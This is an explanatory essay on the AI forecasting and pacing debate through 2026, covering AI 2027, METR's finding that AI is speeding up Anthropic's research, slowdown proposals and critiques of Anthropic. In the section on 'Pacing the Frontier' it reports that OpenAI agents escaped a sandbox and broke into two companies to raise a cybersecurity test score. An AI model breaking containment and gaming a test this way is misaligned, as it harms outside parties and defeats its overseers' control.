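| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
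| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the forecasters, but his forecasts for the first two rows were still far off. He thinks this was partly because he misread the shape of the curve. On many benchmarks, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months, adding two points every half-year gives 10 percent two years after the first score, while doubling every half-year gives 32 percent. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100 percent, but by then the linear forecast is far too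 low.

These scores fit the shared forecast that benchmarks would soon saturate. The two sides still disagree about what the scores imply for work. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their doubts about benchmarks and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* also accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller.

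Reliability accounts for part of that gap. An AI system can meet the 80 percent standard in the table while failing one task in five, but a travel agent who booked the wrong city that often would go out of business. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If booking a trip takes 50 steps and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it completes the booking without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. Real systems may do better because some mistakes are harmless or easy to correct. The forecast about the flight to Paris has three years left.

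The two narrower predictions in "AI as Normal Technology", about forecasting and persuasion, have not clearly failed. In the projection that oliviahelens cited, language models don't match superforecasters until mid-2027, and the persuasion experiment she cited did not test the paper's prediction.

Todd's results raise a doubt about the reasoning behind the first prediction. If skilled human forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, they should not have done worse than company leaders at predicting the future of AI. But company leaders have private information, and Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about political events such as elections.

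### How far behind *AI 2027* is

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February they judged that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July, and Todd gives a later range of 70 to 90 percent.

The scenario has coding automated at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arriving at the end of that year. At 65 percent of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so coding is automated in late 2027 and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029. At 75 percent, the dates are August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February the group also expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow. After allowing for that, they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

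Any single figure for the pace depends on how the graders combine very different predictions. They averaged categories rather than individual predictions because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have made the February figure 75 percent. The graders were grading their own work, but they published the individual results and pointed out their misses. For instance, the scenario had companies worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October 2025.

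A miss on another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, mattered more because the scenario depends on that speedup. The group had concluded that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought, so their estimate of the speedup at the end of that year was about the same as the scenario's starting level. The evidence was also contradictory. A controlled trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while technical staff at Anthropic, in a later survey, typically said AI made them twice as fast at coding.

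Kokotajlo's median forecast for a fully automated coder moved later during 2025, then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group defines that milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Better evidence on research speed came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was helping the company improve its models considerably faster than before.

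Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

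Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. *AI 2027* predicted a boost of 1.9 times for software research by the end of 2026. The two figures measure different things, but a rough comparison suggests that the part of the scenario furthest behind in February has caught up a good deal.

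This matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because they had named recursive self-improvement as the development that would make it more likely that they were wrong. METR found people working faster with AI, not a closed loop in which AI does all the research, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 judgement that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement now looks much too confident.

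A doubling of research speed wouldn't show which forecast is right. If AI does half of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 65 percent, it goes nearly three times as fast, at 80 percent five times, and at 95 percent twenty times. As long as people do a substantial share, that share limits the pace, as both sides agreed in the joint essay. *AI 2027* expects the human share to shrink to nothing, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory, such as the lack of real-world data, to hold progress back. Perhaps the most useful question about the next few years came from a reader of *AI 2027*, who asked what would happen if AI did 60 or 70 percent of the work and people still had to supply the new ideas.

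According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but progress in fields with checkable answers changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Larsen helped him research and write the essay, so his change of mind is not fully independent support for *AI 2027*. Naam (2026) had taken the sceptical side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* six weeks before METR published.

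Narayanan had adjusted his position by July. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously. He argues that his framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as self-improvement. This makes the framework harder to refute but less informative, since his opponents predict exactly that kind of discontinuity. He also makes the bolder claim that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim could prove wrong even if self-improvement happens.

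One of the policy agreements has already run into trouble. Both sides wanted the public to learn about the latest capability trends quickly, so that no company could make rapid progress in secret. Anthropic gave METR access but had the right to redact its report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, in which case the disclosure both sides asked for could also accelerate the race that *AI 2027* warns about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

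### Money and jobs

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected, and faster than *AI 2027* predicted. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026.

Some of that apparent acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company starts with revenue of $10 billion that multiplies by 3.5 each year, and another starts with $1 billion that multiplies by 10, their combined revenue multiplies by 4.1 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, although neither company's growth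 rate has changed.

Revenue is still evidence against slow adoption, since customers are paying for AI and not just trying it. But $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of annual US output, and many of the customers are abroad. AI companies can grow very fast for several years before the rest of the economy looks very different.

Todd finds that AI has so far had no large effect on employment or GDP, as he and most other forecasters had expected. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 percent, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman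 also estimated that data centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend.

Layoff counts can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or stop hiring junior staff because of AI without laying anyone off. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, so the national figures could hide real harm to workers in those fields.

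Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a calm job market like this one, but it is only weak evidence against *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are trying to automate their own research before other work, such as law. He therefore expects most people to work much as they do today while AI becomes superintelligent inside those companies. Suppose someone is undecided between the two forecasts and thinks a calm job market in 2026 was 95 percent likely on the normal view and 85 percent likely on Kokotajlo's. Seeing a calm market should raise her confidence in the normal view from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

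### Where this leaves each forecast

*AI 2027* has held up best on what happens inside AI companies. It underestimated revenue, was roughly right about research speed, and took automated research seriously when many others didn't. Its timeline now looks less likely. By the team's own grading, superintelligence by the end of 2027 would require progress to speed up well beyond the current pace. The most dramatic part, in which superintelligence rapidly takes over the economy, remains untested because its starting conditions haven't occurred.

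Events so far have supported the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between what AI can do and what it has changed. AI has produced extraordinary results in mathematics, but there has been no visible break in employment or growth. Events have gone against them most on self-improvement, and they were also too confident that few important tasks resemble chess. Their main prediction is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and a year and a half of slow change covers only a small part of that period.

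Over the next year or two, the speed of research at the leading companies will probably be more informative than unemployment. If it levels off at around twice the old rate while AI takes over more of the work, some bottleneck is limiting it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If it keeps climbing as humans do less of the work, *AI 2027* will have the better explanation, perhaps well before the job figures change.

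## How were proposals to build AI cautiously or slow it down received?

Some middle positions concern how fast AI should be built. *AI 2027* was followed in July 2026 by *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the same authors that sets out what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China hold superintelligence back for a decade. Later that month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Anthropic kept building some of the most advanced AI while warning about where it could lead.

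### Holding superintelligence back until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. The group calls its proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Timewell, the 90-page document also sketches alternatives, including a Plan B that relies on sabotaging China.

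Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, says in *Introducing Plan A* that everything depends on a joint system of AI regulation. In an interview summary, Rodriguez and Cox describe the central deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. The two countries then spend a decade cautiously solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the arrangement reversible.

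The plan is meant to prevent both a loss of human control and a situation in which a small group of executives or officials alone possesses superintelligence, even for a short time. As Buteau explains, it therefore calls for transparent AI research, so that many companies and countries can catch up with the leaders. It is also meant to ensure that no state could safely break the deal by turning a large computing cluster into a secret superintelligence project.

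Deterrence of this kind depends on timing. Suppose a government that cheats would need eight months to get from permitted AI to superintelligence, and inspectors would notice after two. The other side would then have six months to respond, so the cheater would have little to gain. If better methods cut the eight months to one, the cheater would finish before inspectors noticed. The plan therefore has to limit how close to superintelligence anyone may get, as well as detect violations.

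If everyone can see the leading research, no company can build up a hidden lead, but more organizations could cheat. Alexander's plan C, which Buterin attacked in November, takes the opposite approach and relies on careful companies having a large lead. Buterin's own hardware limit would last only a year or two.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the proposal was to delay superintelligence until the world is ready, on the view that people cannot avoid it forever. This differs from calls for an open-ended ban, and critics on both sides discussed the difference.

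### Too short for some readers, too long for others

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) had already made a stricter proposal. It also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, but it sets no date. The agreement would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, while people keep using today's safe applications. Because the parties would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check that no training run exceeded a fixed number of calculations.

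Suppose the limit for a training run is 10^24 calculations and one chip usefully performs 4 × 10^14 a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about three days, while 100 chips hidden in a warehouse would need more than nine months. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large collections of chips. But if researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a run within the limit could produce an ability that once took a thousand times as much computation. This is a good reason for the agreement to restrict dangerous research as well as training, although research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

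Some readers of Plan A wanted it to go further. One asked why governments with so much political will would not simply dismantle the AI chip supply chain. Much of the discussion concerned an alternative called Plan S, a global pause. The main argument against it is that the pause would eventually break down and the race would restart at full speed. A reader suggested that both sides could first destroy a large share of their existing chips, so that any new race would start from further back. Another participant thought heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and counted this among about five plans that could compete with the scenario's plan.

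The argument about collapse also applies to Plan A, which has to survive for a decade with many more capable AI systems in use. Its advantage over a pause is that any government that broke the deal would put rapid economic growth at risk. Rodriguez and Cox report that even under the slowdown, economic growth would be "roughly doubling every year". Whether that refers to the economy or to its rate of growth, it would be far faster than anything in history.

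Readers who wanted no delay thought the plan would give up useful inventions for no good reason. One argued that AI is the best available answer to falling birth rates and weak productivity, and that slowing it would amount to lobotomizing the solution. Another reader replied that even if AI never tried to take over, ordinary competition could gradually push people out of decision-making or lead to an extreme concentration of power.

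The proposal's growth forecast partly answers the complaint about lost benefits, since people would still become much richer on the slow path. But it will not persuade anyone who doubts that AI is so powerful, because the forecasts of enormous growth and of danger both assume that it is. A third reader wanted more attention to the possibility that recursive self-improvement stalls. In that case the treaty would slow progress that was already slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

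These objections come from readers' comments, so they are a poor guide to how many people in either camp hold them. People outside both camps also took the scenario seriously. Kevin Frazier, who questioned Kokotajlo on a Lawfare podcast, described the group's method as "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by working out in detail how it would operate. Alexander wanted readers to apply that test to everyone, for example by asking whether a politician who proposes banning data centres, or gutting safety rules to compete with China, has any idea where all of this will lead.

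### A request from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

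The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that this had shaken even Sam Altman, whom it called a leading proponent of acceleration. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to harden its defences.

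The prisoner's dilemma in the headline explains why employees would turn to the government instead of asking their employers to slow down. In this made-up example, the numbers measure how good each result is for one company, depending on what its rival does.

| The company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

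Without a penalty, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by slowing down together. A penalty makes slowing down better, again whatever the rival does. A government can impose one if it can detect who is racing, which requires the kind of tools the signers asked for. But an American penalty doesn't apply to a Chinese company, which is why Plan A starts with a treaty.

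Prominent attacks on *Pacing the Frontier* are hard to find, but supporters read their own aims into it. The American congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the letter and said the recent break-ins showed the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Mandatory rules that apply now go further than the letter's proposal for tools for a slowdown that may never happen.

The letter probably met no open opposition partly because it demanded so little. People who want to stop AI could object that the condition "if it becomes necessary" lets every signer keep working, since nobody has to say what would count as necessary. Accelerationists could object that once governments have the means to slow AI, they will find reasons to use them. Both objections would be stronger if someone tried to use those means.

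Jacob Coxon went further than the letter and announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Resigning is roughly what people in his position would do under SURA, the proposal that Buterin and Alexander argued over in November.

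The response to Coxon was much rougher than the response to the letter. Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) describes a sudden wave of posts attacking former employees and others who warn about AI. The posters claimed that the warnings were a paid campaign to promote left-wing or globalist politics, or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying these posts for their own reasons. He runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, so he has a side in the dispute, but he accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI. The posts were mostly about who was paying for the warnings, which does not settle whether they are true.

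### Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's position is harder to judge because it consists of actions as well as arguments. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that in June 2026 the company called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The same issue covered the release of Anthropic's most capable model to date.

David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulation by spreading fear. He repeated the charge, which he calls "regulatory capture", in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic would frighten the government into passing rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily follow them, which would eliminate startups and open models as competitors.

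Regulation can favor large companies over small ones. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a startup earning $5 million will have to close. A badly needed rule would have the same effect, however, so a large company's ability to afford a rule does not show that its reasons for supporting it are dishonest. Fortune's headline noted that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

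Another critic in the same report complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centres and made business harder. That fits badly with Sacks's theory, because if the warnings damage the industry that Anthropic sells to, they are an expensive way to gain an advantage over startups. The critic also thought Anthropic imagined a future in which only it and the US government decide who gets access to the strongest AI.

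Bokhari (2026) likewise accuses Anthropic of refusing openness and competition in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed an open letter that July in favour of models with downloadable weights. Three days after the letter, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on such models. He repeated his warnings about authoritarian governments and biological attacks, and called for action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic's products from cheaper copies, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason matters more to the company.

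A draft federal law that Anthropic had written leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, the head of the company's federal affairs team, defended it by saying that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as legislation. He said the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law, partly because Amodei's latest ideas about pace were too new. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who is worried about AI risk, quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He replies that a bill a company circulates is its opening request, so starting with a compromise was a bad sign.

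A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation. Many accelerationists want state laws overridden, so the draft is little evidence that Anthropic was pushing for rules too strict for anyone else, though it does support a broader suspicion that the company prefers rules that suit it.

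### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence public attack on the company. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, although it has weakened its pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

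More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause. Guillaume Verdon of e/acc also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. So did Émile Torres, who helped develop the TESCREAL critique of both camps. Few if any other documents about AI have been signed by people from all three sides of the debate.

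In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark called Anthropic the worst offender on self-improvement. He said its executives warn the public that the technology could cause extinction but boast to prospective investors that it is a competitive advantage. His colleague Anthony Aguirre wanted the company to stop working on self-improvement immediately and push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

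Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason for signing that an accelerationist could share. In a statement reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), he said that the signers agree about very little, but all see a danger when a company comes to believe that its dominance will benefit everyone. Verdon has argued since 2022 against letting a few people steer technology, so he probably signed for this reason too, and not because Anthropic had become less willing to pause.

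The coalition could agree that Anthropic's lobbying was "self-serving" because people could believe this for opposite reasons. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation. The Future of Life Institute complains that it wants too little, and points out that the company would not back California's SB-1047 until legislators had removed important provisions.

The charge about weakened pledges concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company should slow down or add safeguards. Constantin reports that, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from the policy in February 2026. METR found in its November assessment that AI was already speeding up the company's research, which gives some support to the signers' complaint about self-improvement.

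Anthropic seems not to have answered the statement directly. Its closest reply came in September, after Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its scaling policy. The tests are a relevant answer to the charge of carelessness, but the policy is a weaker one, since the later complaint was that Anthropic had removed the promise in it that would have hurt the company most.

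### Racing more safely than the competition

One argument for Anthropic's position that deserves an answer is that if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, it may be better for careful people to build it first. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), summarizes the leaders of AI companies as saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

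Whether that is right depends on how much the careful company speeds up everyone else. Suppose that without it, the winner of the race has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. But joining also speeds up the race, which leaves its rivals less time for safety. The total risk is 0.4 × 10 percent plus 0.6 × the rivals' new risk, so joining lowers the total only if the rivals' risk stays below about 27 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows how a company can be safer than all its competitors and still make the world more dangerous. It also explains why critics care so much about Anthropic's role in speeding up research.

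Soares argues that anyone who joins such a race takes on a greater duty to change the conditions that seem to make racing necessary, though he does not claim to know whether joining is moral. He also argues that Anthropic's leaders are not acting as though they believe their own warnings, citing a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei had earlier put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

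Mowshowitz is more sympathetic. He credits Anthropic with bold stands that required some sacrifice and with a safety culture that is relatively strong, though still inadequate. He thinks a person's verdict on the company should depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful work and good intentions are enough, Anthropic is a good company to have in the lead, but otherwise its being the best of the available companies doesn't help much.

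### An objection to the position or to the conduct?

If Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin are wrong, they can do little damage except by persuading people, and readers can test their arguments without considering how they earn a living. Anthropic's position has direct effects because the company is building the technology it warns about, and it also has far more to gain. The Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that the company was going public even as its chief executive warned of a threat to humanity. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

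A warning from someone with a financial interest can still be true, but the interest makes outside checks more important. It also changes which criticisms are fair. When a company commits to a pause to gain trust and then withdraws the commitment, people can agree that it has become less trustworthy even if they disagree about whether a pause is a good idea. That criticism doesn't apply to an essayist, who has no such commitment to break. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fall in between because they argue as individuals, but many presumably own shares in the companies they want the government to be able to slow down.

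One way to tell the two kinds of objection apart is to ask whether a critic would be satisfied if Anthropic did everything it says a responsible developer should do. Soares might be, at least in part, because much of his complaint is that the company's behaviour doesn't match its words. The leaders of PauseAI would not, because they don't want anyone to build such systems. Verdon probably would not either, since the company would still control the most powerful AI, however carefully it did so. For these last signers, the statement expresses opposition to the middle position as well as to the company.

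The choice of target suggests that conduct mattered more to the coalition as a whole. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, yet Wolf signed a statement against Anthropic. The share sale also made November an obvious moment to challenge the company's reputation. *Plan A* and *Pacing the Frontier* also take a middle position on pace, and neither provoked a joint attack from the two camps. But neither has yet forced anyone to slow down, so accelerationists have had less to oppose.

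## Why do opposed groups reject the middle, and does attack from both sides show it is right?

Opposed groups don't always reject the middle. Both camps praised Buterin's first essay, for example. When they do reject it, their reasons may have little to do with the argument. Psychologists have found several habits of judgment that could turn opposed groups against the same person, although none of their experiments was about AI.

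### Two views of the same news

Vallone, Ross and Lepper named the hostile media effect in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Of these students, 68 favoured Israel, 27 favoured the Arab side and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7.

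Part of the gap came from different standards, because someone who believes nearly all the facts favour one side will find a balanced report unfair. But the students also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students thought 42 percent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 percent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 percent. Each group expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Partisans who considered themselves well informed saw more bias than the rest, so knowing a subject well may not make people less likely to see a report as biased.

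The researchers had no independent measure of whether the coverage was fair. The neutral students rated it 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' rating, so that group's complaint may have been partly justified. The better-informed neutral students gave ratings midway between those of the two sides.

The effect also seems to occur only when people feel strongly. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same team telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent thought the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89 percent thought it hurt their own candidate. After the election, the team asked people to rate particular articles and didn't find this pattern, but by then few of them cared much about the campaign. Psychologists have since found the effect in scores of experiments and surveys.

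Scientific American's *Why Is the Media Biased against Us, Not Them?* describes reporters who receive a flood of complaints however hard they try to be objective. Vallone and colleagues expected referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators to have the same trouble. These people are all supposed to be impartial, whereas Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a position, so a reader who thinks they disagree with her is usually right. The hostile media effect therefore better predicts each camp's reaction to a newspaper's account of the AI debate than its reaction to an essay on d/acc.

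### How far away a moderate seems

People with firm views may also misjudge how far a moderate view is from their own. The classic evidence comes from Oklahoma, which in the late 1950s was the only American state that completely banned making and selling spirits. Jackman and Sherif note in *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue* that five attempts to repeal the ban had failed.

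In 1957 the psychologists Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif played people a speech that mildly favoured allowing alcohol. They recruited about 180 committed supporters of the ban, mostly through temperance and religious groups, but only about 25 committed opponents. Both groups tended to hear the speech as further from their own view than it was, which psychologists call "contrast". People whose own views were close to the speech judged it more accurately.

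Contrast could make a moderate lose friends on both sides. Suppose 0 means stopping AI, 10 means building it as fast as possible, and an essay's position is 5. If a reader at 0 places the essay at 7 and a reader at 10 places it at 3, each thinks it is seven points away, and both believe the author is closer to their opponents than to them.

People can also move toward a view that differs from their own. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland give the example of someone who expects peaceful atomic power within five years. On hearing that experts expect it to take at least ten, he may raise his estimate to six or seven. In other conditions, people reject the new view and hold their old one more firmly. When the team tested the idea with weights, a reference weight slightly heavier than the others made the others feel heavier, while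 a much heavier one made them feel lighter.

This could explain why each camp found its own ideas in Buterin's essay, since he had told each that d/acc was close to what it already believed. But the theory can explain both praise and attack, so it is not much use unless someone measures the distance between the views in advance. The Oklahoma study also included very few opponents of the ban, and its participants may have used the words on the scale differently, so that someone who never drinks might call a speech "wet" without misunderstanding it.

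### Harsher judgment of one's own side

Groups can be harder on their own members than on outsiders. In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked Belgians to rate a person who was either Belgian or North African. They rated an unlikeable Belgian lower than an unlikeable North African, and a likeable Belgian higher than a likeable North African. In a second experiment, this happened only with traits that mattered to how the group saw itself. The usual explanation of this "black sheep effect" is that a bad member threatens the group's image, so the others condemn him to protect it.

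*The black sheep effect* summarizes a later experiment that is closer to a political dispute. People rated a defector from their own team to a rival more negatively than a defector from the other team.

The effect also appears outside studies of student volunteers. Cranmer and Cranmer (2013), in *The Impact of Hispanic and White Group Cues on Attitudes*, used data from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Respondents who weren't Hispanic themselves judged a Hispanic person with alcoholism less negatively than a white one.

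But harsh ratings don't always lead to harsh treatment. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015) had 52 students play a competitive game in groups of four. The students rated aggressive members of their own group more harshly than aggressive outsiders, but did not retaliate against them more.

The usual explanation, that condemning deviant members protects the group, is also in some doubt. *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19* (Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter, 2026) reports two studies in which participants judged Covid rule-breakers in their own group more harshly than people who followed the rules. The studies found no evidence that group identity or a sense of threat made any difference, though both should matter if condemnation protects the group. *Perceived Entitativity and the Black-Sheep Effect* (Lewis and Sherman,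 2010) notes that people sometimes judge unpleasant outsiders more harshly than unpleasant members of their own group, and suggests that this depends on the kind of group.

The black sheep effect requires critics to regard their target as one of their own. Buterin's critics may have seen him that way, since he counted himself among technology's enthusiasts. The effect doesn't explain Alexander's objections to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never belonged to his camp. It is consistent with the decision to single out Anthropic because it calls itself a safety company, but so is the simpler explanation that Anthropic had made promises and withdrawn them.

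### Distrust of people who won't choose

Someone who refuses to take a side may seem to be hiding something. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, tested this in eleven experiments with 4,383 people. In one, participants read about a businessman considering a run for office who was asked whether American football players should be free to kneel during the national anthem. Some read that he openly disagreed with his audience, and others that he called the issue complex and said he couldn't take a side. The first group rated his trustworthiness 5.39 on a seven-point scale, and the second rated it 3.48. Even participants who shared the audience's view trusted him more when he opposed it.

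The reason seems to be that people read silence as disagreement. In another experiment, participants thought a public figure who avoided a question in front of liberals was probably conservative, and one who avoided it in front of conservatives was probably liberal.

The distrust also affected choices about money. When 402 people chose a partner for a game with real payments, 61 percent preferred someone who openly disagreed with them about guns to someone who had declined to take a side. But in a similar game where the researchers assigned the partners, participants cooperated with both kinds at nearly the same rate, 73 and 71 percent. The rate was 90 percent with partners who agreed with them.

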